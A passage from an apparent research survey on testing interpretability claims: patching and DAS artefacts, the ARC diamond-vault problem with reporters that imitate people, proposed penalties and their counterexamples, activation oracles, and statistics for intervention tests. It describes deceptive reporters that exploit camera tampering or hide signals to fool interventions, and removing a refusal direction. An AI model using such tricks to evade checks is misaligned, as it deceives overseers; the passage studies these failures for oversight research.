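The drop of 0.3 points is slightly larger than the drop from random deletions, so the subspace may contribute a little. Sutter and colleagues also warn that later components may have compensated for the deletion. But about 45% of random two-digit sums need a carry, so accuracy would probably have fallen much further if the model needed this subspace to carry. Together with the carry that adds seven, this is good evidence that the search created the control, though the model could still have a variable for carrying.

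### Why part of an activation can outdo the whole

The size of an effect can be enough to make a result suspicious. Copying only a learned subspace often changes a model's output more than copying the entire activation does, even though the activation includes the subspace. *Whose Effect Is It?*, also from November 2026, gives a general explanation.

Let Δ = h_s − h_b be the difference between the two activations, and let g be the gradient of the output, which measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in each direction. For small changes, a swap along a direction d has the effect

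e(d) = (g·d)(d·Δ).

The factor d·Δ is how far the swap moves the activation along d, and g·d is how strongly the output responds to that movement. The effects of a complete set of perpendicular directions add up to g·Δ, the effect of copying the whole activation. So swapping along one direction can have a larger effect than copying the whole activation only if the combined effect of the other directions has the opposite sign.

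The paper's example has two dimensions. The input changes only the first coordinate, so Δ = (1, 0).

| Gradient g | Whole activation | Best single direction | Direction perpendicular to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1.207 | −0.207 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

In both cases, the best direction lies halfway between Δ and g. With g = (1, 1), a swap along it moves the activation by 0.354 along the second coordinate, which the input did not change. Also swapping along the perpendicular direction would cancel this movement. With g = (0, 1), the output doesn't depend on what the input changed, so copying the whole activation has no effect, as it should. The learned swap still has an effect of 0.5, because its direction again combines a disconnected direction with a dormant one.

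For any Δ and g, the largest possible effect of one direction is

½ (g·Δ + |g||Δ|).

So even when g·Δ is zero, a large difference between the activations and a sensitive output leave plenty of room for a false effect.

### What the training objective adds

The usual loss for DAS keeps falling as the intended answer becomes more likely, even after the effect exceeds that of copying the whole activation. The paper tested how much this matters in 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. At the last activation before the output, copying the whole activation reproduces the source run's answer exactly. DAS with the usual loss exceeded the effect of this full copy in 1,096 of the 1,124 cases where some direction clearly could, and its median effect was 1.6 to 3 times as large, depending on the model. When the loss was changed to match the size of the full copy's effect, DAS differed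 from that target by a median of 3%. This change removed most of the excess, so the excess came mainly from the training objective.

The pattern also appeared in earlier layers. In six models with up to a billion parameters, DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. At 4,300 locations, DAS had a positive effect but copying the whole activation had no significant effect, even when combined with another part of the sentence. Most of these DAS effects were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of changing the input itself and nine in ten below 43%. But a researcher who searches many layers and reports the strongest result could easily pick one of the large effects.

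One of the paper's examples is a review that begins "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it". Patching the whole state at the verb in layer 10 of Qwen2.5-0.5B has about 9% of the effect of changing the input, while swapping only the learned direction has 86%. Most of the extra effect comes from attention. The learned swap makes the last token attend more to the verb, and holding attention at its base values removes 89% of the swap's effect. In models that use lookbacks, a learned swap might change which token the model reads and be mistaken for a change in what the model represents about the world.

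Whole-state patching is a useful reference because it involves no search. But comparing effect sizes can't catch every false variable. In Makelov and colleagues' toy network, patching the mixture has exactly the same effect as patching the whole activation. Accuracy is a poor measure for the comparison because it can't show which effect is larger once both swaps produce the right answer every time.

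### A false link from the diamond to the guard

The example with g = (0, 1) carries over directly to the vault. Suppose that in a late layer, the predictor has already worked out what the camera shows, and its activation is

h = (3D, V),

with D for the diamond and V for the camera's picture. The scale score is h₁/3 and the report score is h₂. Each prediction is 1 if its score is above 0.5. In this layer the forecast of the guard's words depends only on V, so changing D should have no effect on it.

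The same fake image covers the lens in both runs. The diamond is in place in the base run, so h_b = (3, 1), and gone in the source run, so h_s = (0, 1). Suppose a search returns the direction (0.8, 0.6).

| What the swap copies | Patched activation | Scale score | Report score | Predictions (scale, report) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | (3, 1) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1, 1 |
| the diamond's direction, (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0, 1 |
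| the learned direction, (0.8, 0.6) | (1.08, −0.44) | 0.36 | −0.44 | 0, 0 |
| the whole activation | (0, 1) | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0, 1 |

The learned swap makes the guard say "It's gone", although the camera shows the same picture in both runs. It would also pass both tests from the discussion of joint control for a merged variable. If the source run has a plainly empty pedestal, the patched activation is (0.6, −0.8) and both predictions change. If the base run has the diamond in plain view and the source run has a hidden theft, the activations are the same as in the table, and both predictions change again. A researcher would conclude that the predictor doesn't distinguish the fact from the guard's view, although it keeps them in separate coordinates.

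This is a parasite feature rather than a dormant pathway, because neither direction is inactive. The scale forecast uses D, and V varies whenever a thief takes the diamond in plain view. The link works because D is three times as large as V in the activation, so part of the diamond's difference is enough to override the camera's value. Sutter and colleagues' condition for rotations requires the same kind of imbalance. This imbalance may be common in predictors that represent physical facts strongly and a person's view weakly.

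Whole-state patching exposes the false link here only because the diamond is the only difference between the two runs. It would give a false alarm on the Alignment Research Center's pair of worlds, one with a safe diamond and one with a theft hidden by a fake image. In an early layer that holds D and T, copying D into the safe world should make the guard say "It's gone". Copying the whole activation also copies the fake image, so the guard still says "It's there". D alone then has more effect than the whole activation, even though its link to the guard's answer is real.

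### Several explanations of one network

A search with more freedom can make more hypotheses fit. Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that, in the extreme case where the map from activations to variables can be any invertible function, including non-linear ones, any network matches any algorithm. Intuitively, this is because a network usually gives every input a different activation, so a flexible enough map can sort the activations by whatever feature the hypothesis mentions and connect each group to activations that produce the required answer. All the computation that the hypothesis describes could then be in the map rather than in the network.

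That makes the gains from non-linear methods hard to interpret, including the 15 points that a non-linear step added to DAS for a city's country. Restricting the map makes it less likely to create the variable itself but more likely to miss a real one. The results for gender and carrying show that even linear maps can be too flexible.

Even if a search never joins unrelated directions, several explanations may fit the same network equally well. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, describe a 2025 result by Méloux and others, who found that one algorithm can match several circuits and one circuit can match several algorithms. The toy network is a small example, since Makelov and colleagues show that after a rotation of its hidden layer, the mixture takes the role of the unit that carries the number. The network's inputs and outputs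 don't determine which set of coordinates is right.

The late layer in the vault has the same ambiguity. A search for a change in only the scale prediction can find (1, 0), and a search for a change in both predictions can find (0.8, 0.6). If the base runs contain no hidden thefts, both hypotheses score 100%. The predictor's ordinary forecast for a hidden theft would rule out a merged variable, as before. But if the researcher has filtered out runs with hidden thefts or never collected any, intervention scores alone can't distinguish the two hypotheses.

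Sun and Toneva suggest the easier question of whether two networks share an explanation. They generate variants of each network by changing parts that don't matter for the task, then test whether representations differ more between the two networks than among variants of the same one. They tried this on 600 small transformers that detect whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. The average agreement was 0.43 among the four algorithms that sort the list, but 0.01 between those and the two that count. On the name task, it was 0.73 within one of the GPT-2 and Pythia families, 0.92 within the other, and 0.13 between them. The method could compare a predictor with networks that developers have built to keep the fact and the guard's view separate. But it compares representations without identifying what they represent, so it would still depend on those reference networks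 being right.

### When an inactive direction matters

Besides pointing out the faults of one test, Wu and colleagues argue that if a swap along an inactive direction changes the output, that is a fact about the network. They would treat well-supported cases as "evidence of latent causal structure". They are right that inactivity alone doesn't discredit a swap. Swapping V in the vault's causal model can also create a state that no input produces, but it still shows what the guard's words depend on.

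Grant and others (2025) draw a more useful distinction, which Sutter and colleagues summarise. Interventions often push a model into states that it never reaches by itself. This is harmless if later layers don't respond to the unusual part of the state, and pernicious if that part activates a normally inactive pathway. By this standard, the disconnected half of Makelov and colleagues' mixture is harmless, and the problem is the swap's effect on the dormant half.

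Checking whether the patched activation looks normal would not rule out a pernicious effect. A swap along one direction never moves the activation further than the whole difference between the two runs, so the size of the change can look normal. With a parasite feature, the result may even resemble an activation that the model often produces on different inputs. In the vault example, the swap might produce an activation typical of a theft in plain view, while the camera shows a diamond.

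Makelov and colleagues consider another defence of their example, that the feed-forward network might contain two real variables whose opposite effects normally cancel, and the swap changes only one of them. They can't rule this out for a particular layer. But their argument implies that almost every feed-forward network between two communicating parts would contain such a pair, and such precise and widespread cancellation seems unlikely. The direction they found with random weights also counts against this defence.

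The defence of inactive directions therefore helps less than it seems to in deciding what a variable represents. If the predictor uses a variable to predict the report, differences in that variable must be able to change the predicted report when the predictor runs normally. A hidden path from the diamond to the guard's words shows what a researcher could make the predictor forecast, which may be useful for steering it, but does not show how the predictor makes its forecasts now.

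Such a path would matter more if some input could activate it. No input can in the toy network, because the second unit is 0 for every x. *Whose Effect Is It?* leaves open whether an input could do so in trained networks. A researcher who finds a swap that links the diamond to the guard's words could look for footage that has the same effect without any intervention. If such footage exists, the predictor separates the fact from the guard's view only on the kinds of input the researcher had already tried.

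## Can interventions expose a reporter that only imitates people?

A reporter computes its answers from the predictor's internal state, so swaps can show which of the predictor's variables those answers depend on. Suppose the diamond sits behind a fake image and a researcher asks whether it is still there. The direct translator answers with what the predictor represents as true, and the human simulator answers with what a person would conclude from the footage. Both answer "yes". The researcher then copies in the value of D, the variable for the diamond, from a run with an empty pedestal. The direct translator now answers "no", while the human simulator still answers "yes" because the footage has not changed.

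The researcher can run this test only if they know where the diamond variable D is, and in that case they could read D without a reporter. Christiano and colleagues therefore looked for penalties that would steer training away from the human simulator without anyone having to locate D first.

### A penalty for reading late

The simplest penalties apply to the reporter's complexity and computing time. A human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, while a direct translator only has to look up the relevant facts in the predictor. But the translator loses this advantage if the predictor is large enough. If the predictor tracks individual atoms, finding the diamond among them might take more parameters and more time than simulating a person.

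A more promising penalty uses the order in which the predictor works things out, with the predicted footage coming last. Suppose a thief takes the diamond behind a fake screen, and the screen later rips. The direct translator can report that the diamond is gone as soon as the predictor has worked out the theft, but the human simulator has to wait until the predictor has worked out whether the footage will ever reveal it. Christiano and colleagues would let the reporter choose which activations to read and penalise it for the computation needed to produce them. They would also penalise the reporter's own computation, because otherwise it could read only the inputs and redo the predictor's work without penalty.

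Their appendix turns this into an algorithm. The predictor describes what happened with a list of numbers z, which it samples by drawing random noise ε and computing the numbers one after another. For each training example:

1. Take some earlier footage, a sequence of actions and the footage that followed, and have a person ask a question that seems to have a clear answer.
2. Sample z from the predictor's view of what happened, given all of this, and keep the noise ε that produced it.
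3. Give the reporter the question, ε, the earlier footage and the actions, but not z.
4. Adjust the reporter to lower

loss = (how bad the person judges the answer to be) + λ × (the reporter's computing time),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the reporter needs part of z, it has to recompute it from ε, and later parts cost more because they depend on earlier ones. A single time penalty therefore covers both how far downstream the reporter reads and how much work it does itself.

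### The thief who steals only if nobody will notice

Christiano and colleagues also found a case that defeats this penalty. A thief tampers with the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and then steals the diamond only if the theft will go unnoticed. When the tampering happens, people are already certain to think the diamond will be there, although whether it will disappear is still uncertain.

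A reporter trained to answer quickly can take advantage of this by searching for any argument that the diamond will be there or that people will believe it is, and answering "yes" as soon as it finds either. To see what the reporter gains, suppose that in the vault's causal model the predictor computes T (whether there is a fake image), then D, then V (what the camera shows). Each takes 10 units of time, and 1% of training runs have a fake image.

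| Reporter | Stops after computing | Average cost | Answer after a hidden theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| direct translator | D | 20 | "no" |
| human simulator | V | 30 | "yes" |
| shortcut reporter | T if there is a fake image, otherwise D | 19.9 | "yes" |

The shortcut loses no accuracy in training as long as the diamond is still there in every training run with a fake image, for example because the thief gave up. It saves very little computation here, but Christiano and colleagues imagine a predictor so large that each further step takes a great deal of computation and looking for a shortcut takes little by comparison. The result could be worse than an occasional missed theft, because a system that searches for plans the reporter calls safe may itself tamper with the camera to get a "yes".

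The shortcut reporter computes its answer as "D or T", which is the formula for V, so it imitates people without reading the footage. It would pass a test that checked only whether its answers depend on the final footage variable. Swapping D while the image is fake would still expose it, because T alone keeps its answer at "yes".

Similar cases defeat other limits on what the reporter can read. Several entrants in ARC's early 2022 contest for solutions to the vault problem suggested penalising the reporter for reading too many activations. If the reporter can choose which to read, a few may be enough to show what people will believe but not what is true. If it always has to read the same few, even an honest reporter may fail, because the predictor might store facts as a list of sentences whose order depends on what it detected first, so a given fact wouldn't always be in the same activations.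 Giving each reporter a random selection doesn't help if simulating a person takes fewer activations than translating what the predictor has stored, since any selection large enough for translating would probably be large enough for simulating too.

### Changing the internals and keeping the footage

Christiano and colleagues also suggest penalising reporters that work with many different predictors, which amounts to intervening on the whole predictor. A direct translator is specific to one predictor. It might decide whether the diamond is there by checking whether the 38th and 187th variables are equal, so its answers would become nonsense if the predictor stored facts differently. A human simulator needs only the footage, so it would still give sensible answers.

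Nobody can count all the predictors that a reporter works with, so their algorithm searches for the simplest one. Let θ be a predictor's parameters, and let

L(θ) = (how bad people judge the reporter's answers to be when it reads predictor θ) + |θ|²,

where |θ|² is a measure of complexity. Starting from the real predictor, gradient descent looks for an alternative with a lower L. The penalty is

L(real predictor) − L(alternative) + the reporter's own complexity.

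Suppose the real predictor has an L of 100. If a translator of complexity 30 works with no alternative predictor whose L is below 90, its penalty is (100 − 90) + 30 = 40. If a human simulator of complexity 10 works with an alternative whose L is 20, its penalty is (100 − 20) + 10 = 90, so training should favour the translator.

A human simulator can avoid most of this penalty by memorising what the real predictor looks like. Before each answer, it makes a random spot check of the predictor and gives nonsense if the predictor isn't the expected one. It then works with only one predictor, so the first two terms cancel. What it has memorised still adds to its penalty, which in the example would be about 10 + 100 = 110, more than the translator's. But if the real predictor were simpler, with an L of 15, the penalty would be only 25, less than the translator's complexity of 30.

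A predictor can be simple to describe and still hard to translate. A simulation of physics may need only a few laws, but picking out a diamond among its atoms may take a long description. But Christiano and colleagues note that a good predictor also has to describe likely starting conditions, including people, and that these are not simple. They doubt that this makes the penalty work, but do not consider the question settled.

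The reporter that makes spot checks is very sensitive to the predictor's internals, although it never uses them to find the diamond. A researcher testing for honesty therefore has to look at how the answers change, not just whether they change.

### Rewarding answers that depend on more than the footage

Some entrants wanted to reward reporters whose answers vary even when the footage is the same. If a safe diamond and a hidden theft produce identical footage, a human simulator gives the same answers about both, while a direct translator gives different ones. But a dishonest reporter can also vary its answers. It can work out which situations a person would consider possible after watching the footage, then use the predictor's state as a random seed to pick one.

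One entry in this group, which received an honourable mention, tried to measure a more specific kind of sensitivity. It computes two sets of gradients with respect to the predictor's view of what happened: G_a, which measures how small changes would affect the reporter's answers, and G_o, which measures how they would affect the predicted footage. It then removes from G_a every component along the directions in G_o, leaving G_a⊥, and sets the penalty to

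|G_a| / |G_a⊥|.

The penalty is large when the answers depend mainly on whatever changes the footage.

In a small version of the vault, let the state be (D, T) and let the footage depend on D + T, so its gradient is (1, 1). A human simulator's answers have the same gradient, so removing the part along (1, 1) leaves nothing and the penalty is infinite. The direct translator's gradient is (1, 0). The same removal leaves (0.5, −0.5), and the penalty is about 1.41.

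But real footage has millions of pixels. Suppose one of them darkens too slightly for a person to notice when a fake image goes up. The footage then has a second gradient, (0, 1), and the two gradients together span every direction in the state. Nothing remains of the direct translator's gradient either, so the translator gets the same infinite penalty as the human simulator.

The entrants argued that the random-seed objection doesn't apply to their method, because it uses the predictor's whole probability distribution instead of one sample from it, and because a reporter that randomised its answers would lose accuracy in training. However, the randomness can be tiny. When a human simulator is almost certain of its answer, small changes in the state barely affect that answer, so |G_a| is small. Adding an equally small dependence on something irrelevant then improves the ratio while barely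 reducing accuracy. The entrants also found a counterexample in which the predictor already models what people would say about hypothetical footage, and the reporter uses that model.

### Making the reporter define the intervention

Abram Demski's entry judges whether the predictor's state changes in a sensible way. As ARC describes it, the procedure has five steps:

1. A person questions the reporter about a real run.
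2. The person picks a question and a different answer, such as "no" to whether the diamond is there.
3. A search finds the smallest change to the predictor's state that makes the reporter give that answer.
4. The predictor recomputes everything that depends on the changed state.
5. The reporter, which has not been told about the change, answers further questions, and the person judges whether the answers are plausible.

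The reporter's own answers thus determine which variable the search alters, so nobody has to find D beforehand. Suppose the diamond is in place, the camera is clear, and the requested answer is "no". With a direct translator, the smallest change should set D to 0. With a reporter that simulates the guard, it may set only V to 0. The recomputed footage shows an empty pedestal in both cases, but the predicted scale reading is zero in the first and still the diamond's weight in the second.

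The person should therefore look at the predictor's forecasts as well as the reporter's answers. The answers alone would seem plausible, because a simulated guard who saw an empty pedestal would also say that the scale reads zero. The person can also ask for a change that makes the reporter report a theft but leaves the footage the same. No such change exists for an ordinary human simulator, because its answer depends only on the footage. The person doesn't need to understand how the theft could happen, which matters because people can't label thefts that are too complicated for them.

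Demski's *ELK Thought Dump* explains why it is risky to intervene on the predictor's computation as if it had the same causal structure as the world. The two structures may differ if the predictor infers causes from their effects. For example, if it infers a theft from footage of an empty pedestal, the footage comes before the theft in the computation. Changing the predictor's variable for the theft would then leave the footage unchanged, even though the variable does represent the theft. Demski's version therefore trains the reporter to make the changes itself, so that the predictor reasons as if the requested event had happened.

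ARC gave the entry a prize because it survived all the counterexamples published before the contest. ARC then described two new problems. One is that an answer may depend on many scattered parts of the predictor, so no small, clean change corresponds to removing the diamond.

The second is a reporter that fakes the intervention by monitoring one fixed part of the predictor, which ARC calls the signal. While the signal looks normal, the reporter simulates a person watching the footage. If someone has altered the signal, the reporter decodes the alteration as a message, such as "suppose the diamond has gone", and simulates a person who has been told this. Writing the message takes a smaller change than altering the predictor's whole account of the scene, so the search selects it. The message gives the reporter everything that the person assumed, and its answers pass every check for plausibility.

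Demski had found much the same problem, and noticed that such a reporter looks suspicious because it always reads from the same place. But a reporter could spread the message over many places. Noise might erase the message, unless the reporter repeated it often enough. The noise might also disrupt a direct translator more than it disrupted the imitator.

The signal resembles the dormant directions that can mislead a learned swap. Copying values from real runs would avoid this problem, because the signal looks normal in all of them. But the researcher would then have to decide which values to copy, which the search was supposed to make unnecessary.

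### From counterexamples to trained reporters

These counterexamples show that each penalty could fail, but not that it would fail in practice. The Alignment Research Center rejects a method if it can describe any plausible case in which the method eventually fails, and it acknowledges that this standard may miss methods that exploit the structure of real networks. Friedl and colleagues' later impossibility theorem doesn't rule out the penalties either, because it covers only training that depends on behaviour.

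The Alignment Research Center has since moved towards explaining predictions instead of penalising reporters. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes finding the normal reason a diamond appears on camera, then checking whether that reason applies to each new prediction. Normally, the image stays the same because the camera keeps receiving light from the same stable arrangement of atoms. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the image stays the same only because the thief copied the diamond's appearance.

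One suggested experiment resembles the vault with a scale. In a grid world, a diamond sits on a pressure plate while two cameras report the colour of whatever is in front of them. A robot can push rocks around, and after 200 steps a thief wakes up. A model learns to predict the sensor readings, and the task is to tell whether the diamond stayed in place or other objects of the right colour and weight ended up in front of the cameras and on the plate. The centre expects that simply training a classifier would work here, because simulating a person is no easier than tracking the diamond. Solving the task by explaining the model's predictions would be harder and more informative.

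Finding such explanations is the main difficulty. *Returning to ARC*, a 2026 post by the centre's executive director, gives the centre about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. The director still expects explanations to help developers define training losses in terms of what causes a model's predictions, but the centre has spent little time on that idea recently.

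*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains a language model under oversight of varying quality, in the hope that the model will answer as an ideal evaluator would once it is in use. ARC had considered a similar idea in its contest. Developers would label each answer with how careful the evaluator was, then ask the model to answer for a more careful evaluator than any in the training data. ARC objected that the model might just learn how the labels were produced, and behave badly when asked for a level of care that could never have occurred. Even if the method works as intended, the model may imitate a better evaluator who still misses some tampering.

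Researchers have built reporters for real language models. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains a language model to take another model's activations as part of its prompt and answer questions about them. For example, researchers might insert activations from a film review and ask whether the sentiment is positive. Harder tests include recovering a secret word from a model trained to hide it.

These oracles have a problem much like that of the human simulator. An oracle might reconstruct the text that produced the activations and answer from that text alone, without using anything the other model computed from it. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that, on a common set of tests, a model given only the text did as well as or better than methods that read activations. Good scores on those tests therefore don't show that a method reads anything beyond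 the text. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, report that the same confound makes oracles hard to evaluate, and that oracles also give made-up and vague answers. Their improved training made the oracles much more pleasant to use but only marginally more capable.

Oracles can also fail to report what an activation contains. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studies oracles that develop blind spots for particular concepts after further training, so it measures separately whether a concept is readable from the activation and whether the oracle names it. If an oracle doesn't mention a theft, that is weak evidence that the model it reads has no variable for a theft.

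## How should such a test be run, and how sure can it make us?

Each of the errors described so far calls for a precaution. To test whether a variable in the vault's predictor stands for the diamond, a researcher can take these steps in order:

1. Write down the rival causal models and the outputs on which they disagree, so that the results can't fit all of them equally well.
2. Build matched pairs of base and source runs that include divergence cases, so that a variable for the guard's view can't pass as one for the diamond.
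3. Fix the thresholds for success, so that nobody can redescribe a failure as a weaker success.
4. Search for the subspace on one set of pairs and test it on another, because a search also fits the accidents of its own data.
5. Measure both predictions after every swap, because one prediction alone can't reveal a shared variable.
6. Compare the result with random subspaces of the same size and with whole-state patching, to catch general disruption and effects that the search has inflated.
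7. Remove the variable from unaltered runs, to catch control that exists only when someone intervenes.
8. Repeat the test with new wording and in other models, in case the result depends on one template or one training run.

Researchers have to complete the first three steps before seeing any results, because afterward they can usually find a causal model that fits.

### Deciding what would count against the claim

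Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, ask researchers to specify three things. The estimand is the exact quantity they want to know, such as how often swapping the candidate variable behind a fake image changes the guard's predicted words. The intervention class is the set of changes they can make, such as swaps of one subspace in one layer. The equivalence class is the set of explanations they can't tell apart using those changes. For example, if every run has a clear camera, the diamond variable D and the merged variable M are in the same class.

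Repeating an experiment doesn't distinguish between explanations that predict the same result. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) gives an example from machine translation, where a model may base a word's gender on direct information about gender or on a person's profession. To tell which explanation is right, we have to test the model on unfamiliar inputs for which the two predict different results.

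For the vault, the researcher might require that swapping D behind a fake image changes the predicted scale reading in at least 95% of pairs and the guard's predicted words in at most 5%. If the words change in 20% of pairs, the claim fails. Without the threshold, the researcher might be tempted to say that the variable "mostly" represents the diamond. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) defends numerical thresholds for this reason. The exact numbers are somewhat arbitrary, as Barez and colleagues concede about their own evaluation framework, so it helps to report the raw rates too.

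Some tests neither pass nor fail. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which rules a model keeps during pretraining, committed its predictions to version control before the data existed. It allowed predictions to be marked "unscoreable" if the intervention or the measurement failed its own validity check. Of eight predictions about rescuing a rule, three passed, three failed and two were unscoreable. In the vault, a swap would be unscoreable if the predictor already got the base run wrong.

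### An example with plus and minus signs

Agarwal, J. and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, followed most of these steps. They studied an error in which a language model writes one wrong plus or minus sign partway through a calculation and does the rest correctly. They used 1,000 solutions to choose the layers, a direction for the sign and the thresholds, and fixed these choices before scoring 2,253 new solutions. Of the 29 registered checks, 23 passed, and they report the six that failed.

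In Llama-3.3-70B, subtracting the direction corrected a wrong minus in 13 of 14 new integration problems. Random directions of matched size had no such effect. When the answer is already correct, the subtraction should make a minus wrong and leave a plus unchanged. In Llama it left all 72 correct pluses unchanged. In Mistral-Small it made correct answers of both kinds wrong, so the direction there is less specific than its effect on errors suggests.

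The fifth model, Phi-4, shows why the last step matters. The team located the sign in its late layers as clearly as in the other models, but the same subtraction changed almost nothing. Phi-4 writes the sign redundantly across about 15 layers. Someone who had tested only Llama might have expected the method to work everywhere.

A different result in a second model doesn't necessarily mean that the first result was wrong. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested three models from one family, each of which recalls countries' capitals at least 99.9% of the time. The smallest set of attention heads that could carry the answer had two heads in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and three in both the smaller and the larger model.

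He et al. also provide a clear example of removing a variable from ordinary runs. Five models refused 65% to 91% of harmful requests, but at most 1.4% after the team removed a single direction from their activations. He et al. conclude that refusal depends on that direction. Joshi et al., who use refusal as their own example, would allow a narrower conclusion, that intervening on the direction changes refusal under the tested conditions. On their view, the result doesn't establish that this is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect would hold for new ways of tricking the model. The narrower reading seems safer, since other interventions might stop refusals too.

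Scores for removal need a baseline. Barez and colleagues define necessity as

1 − (performance without the variable / normal performance).

If the predictor always forecasts correctly whether the scale will show the diamond's weight, and removal reduces its accuracy to chance (50%), the score is only 0.5. That score looks like partial dependence, even though the predictor's forecasts no longer carry any information about the answer.

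### What a sample supports

If the true failure rate is p, the chance that all n independent pairs pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. For n = 300, this chance is 5% when p is about 1%. If all 300 pairs pass, the researcher can say with 95% confidence that the explanation fails in fewer than about 1% of such pairs. With no failures, the limit is roughly 3/n, so a limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000 pairs. A single failure in 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%. By a similar calculation, 13 successes in 14 attempts show only that the true success rate is probably above 70%.

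The pairs have to be independent. Eighteen scenes can be combined into 306 ordered pairs, but one odd scene would appear in 34 of them, so the evidence is much weaker than it would be from 306 independent pairs.

The limit also applies only to the mix of inputs the researcher sampled. Suppose the predictor has a merged variable M, and the researcher wants to rule out a separate diamond variable D, using pairs that differ on whether the diamond is there. Only base runs with a fake image distinguish the two. If a share f of base runs has one, ruling out D with 95% confidence takes log(20) / −log(1 − f) pairs, rounded up.

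| Base runs with a fake image | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 0% | no number is enough |
| 1% | 299 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 50% | 5 |
| 100% | 1 |

He and colleagues prove a general version of this. They define the information distance of a claim as the average evidence from each trial against the most similar mechanism for which the claim is false. If the distance is zero, no amount of data can establish the claim. Otherwise, for a test with error rate α that is sure to confirm a true claim, the average number of trials needed is at least log(1/α) divided by the distance. In the table, the distance is −log(1 − f). Choosing better base runs can therefore be far more efficient than collecting more of the same kind.

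Searching through many candidates also makes the best score less reliable, because it is probably partly luck. Experiments by He and colleagues measured this using claims that some small set of attention heads carries the answer more often than a given threshold. A common method is to estimate each set's success rate on a batch of prompts and accept the claim if any estimate is above the threshold. When the best set's true rate was half a percentage point below the threshold, this method wrongly accepted the claim 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. Their test, which accounts for the number of candidates, accepted no false claims in 3,600 trials.

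They then registered 223 claims about seven language models, along with how much work they expected each test to take, and confirmed 220 of them with between 32 and about 45,000 interventions. Showing that some set of heads is enough takes far fewer interventions than showing that no smaller set is. Ruling out every head individually in a model took about 1,000 interventions, and ruling out every pair took 100,000 to 300,000. Likewise, in the vault, a researcher could show with fairly few interventions that one subspace controls the predicted scale reading, but showing that nothing else in the predictor does would be much harder.

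### Looking at the results before the test is over

These calculations assume that the researcher chose the number of pairs in advance. In practice, people check the results as they come in and stop when the evidence seems convincing, which makes a lucky streak more likely to end the test. Asiaee offers confidence statements that stay valid however often the researcher checks and whenever they stop.

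One version works like a series of bets. Suppose the researcher wants to show that swaps succeed more than 90% of the time. An imaginary bettor starts with one coin and bets against the hypothesis that the rate is exactly 90%. Each swap scores B = 1 if it succeeds and B = 0 if it fails, and multiplies the bettor's money by

1 + λ(B − 0.9),

where λ is a stake that the bettor chose before the swap. If the true rate is 90%, the bets are fair, and the chance that the bettor *ever* reaches 20 coins is at most 1 in 20. If the rate is lower, bets on success lose money on average, so the chance is no higher. When the bettor does reach 20 coins, the researcher can therefore reject every rate up to 90% with 95% confidence.

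Asiaee limits the stake to one half. With no failures, the money grows by up to 5% per swap, so passing 20 coins takes at least 62 swaps. In Asiaee's experiment, a network compared with an identical copy of itself took 64, because the stake starts at zero and grows over the first few trials. Showing a rate above 99% would take about 600 swaps without a failure, twice as many as in the fixed sample. A bettor who staked everything each time would need 299, but would lose everything at the first failure.

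The betting method works best when the scores vary little. In one test on simplified versions of a small image classifier, it confirmed 90% agreement with the original after 64 runs, while a simpler method that ignores how much the scores vary needed 1,141. In GPT-2 small, the betting method needed 357 prompts to confirm that restoring 13 attention heads recovers on average at least 95% of the model's preference for the right name. The simpler method couldn't confirm this with 2,000 prompts.

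Asiaee's method also lets researchers choose more of the interventions they expect to fail, then weights the results so the estimate still describes the original mix. But the base inputs still come from the original distribution, so fake images would remain as rare as before. The method also has a more basic limit, which Asiaee acknowledges. It makes the estimate of a score reliable but doesn't establish that the explanation is right. A parasite feature could get a high score with a very narrow interval around it.

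### When the average hides the deception

A precise average can also be a poor guide to the inputs that matter most. In the earlier example with fake images in 1% of runs, the wrong hypothesis that D is a merged variable failed on only 0.5% of all pairs, but on half of the pairs with a fake image. It would get through 300 randomly chosen pairs without a failure 22% of the time.

Fake images may also become more common once the predictor is in use, because the vault's system selects plans by how good their footage looks. If half of the chosen plans involved a fake image, the same hypothesis would fail on 25% of pairs, even though nothing inside the predictor had changed. We couldn't learn this failure rate from the original average.

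The researcher should therefore report a separate score for each combination of diamond and camera. If each of the four groups has 300 pairs and no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 1% for any one group, or about 1.5% if all four limits are to hold together with 95% confidence.

That works if the researcher already knows which groups to separate. The method in *Bucketing the Good Apples* can find some of them by linking pairs of inputs when swaps between them have the predicted effect in both directions. Li and colleagues applied it to Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, with lists of ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer". They hypothesized that the model finds the answer to a question by the position of the relevant statement. The method linked only 24% of input pairs. The hypothesis held for questions about the first three statements and the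 last one, and mostly failed for the six in between.

They then trained a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to. A classifier that used only the statement's position selected inputs on which swaps worked 90% of the time. One that used features of the model's activations raised this to 98%. Such a classifier could warn a researcher that an explanation probably doesn't apply to a new piece of footage.

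High scores within a group still need to be compared with the score an untouched model would get. Li and colleagues also studied a subspace that multi-task DAS had learned for the language of cities in Llama-3.1-8B. Swaps succeeded only 14.3% of the time overall, but about 98% of the time among English-speaking cities and among Spanish-speaking ones. Swapping the language between two English-speaking cities should change nothing, so an untouched model would also do well there. Li and colleagues rightly conclude that the subspace doesn't represent language in general.

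The method misses very rare exceptions, as described earlier, and it also depends on what the researcher collected. If none of the footage contains a particular trick, grouping the footage won't show how well the explanation accounts for that trick.

### Do researchers state what their conclusions assume?

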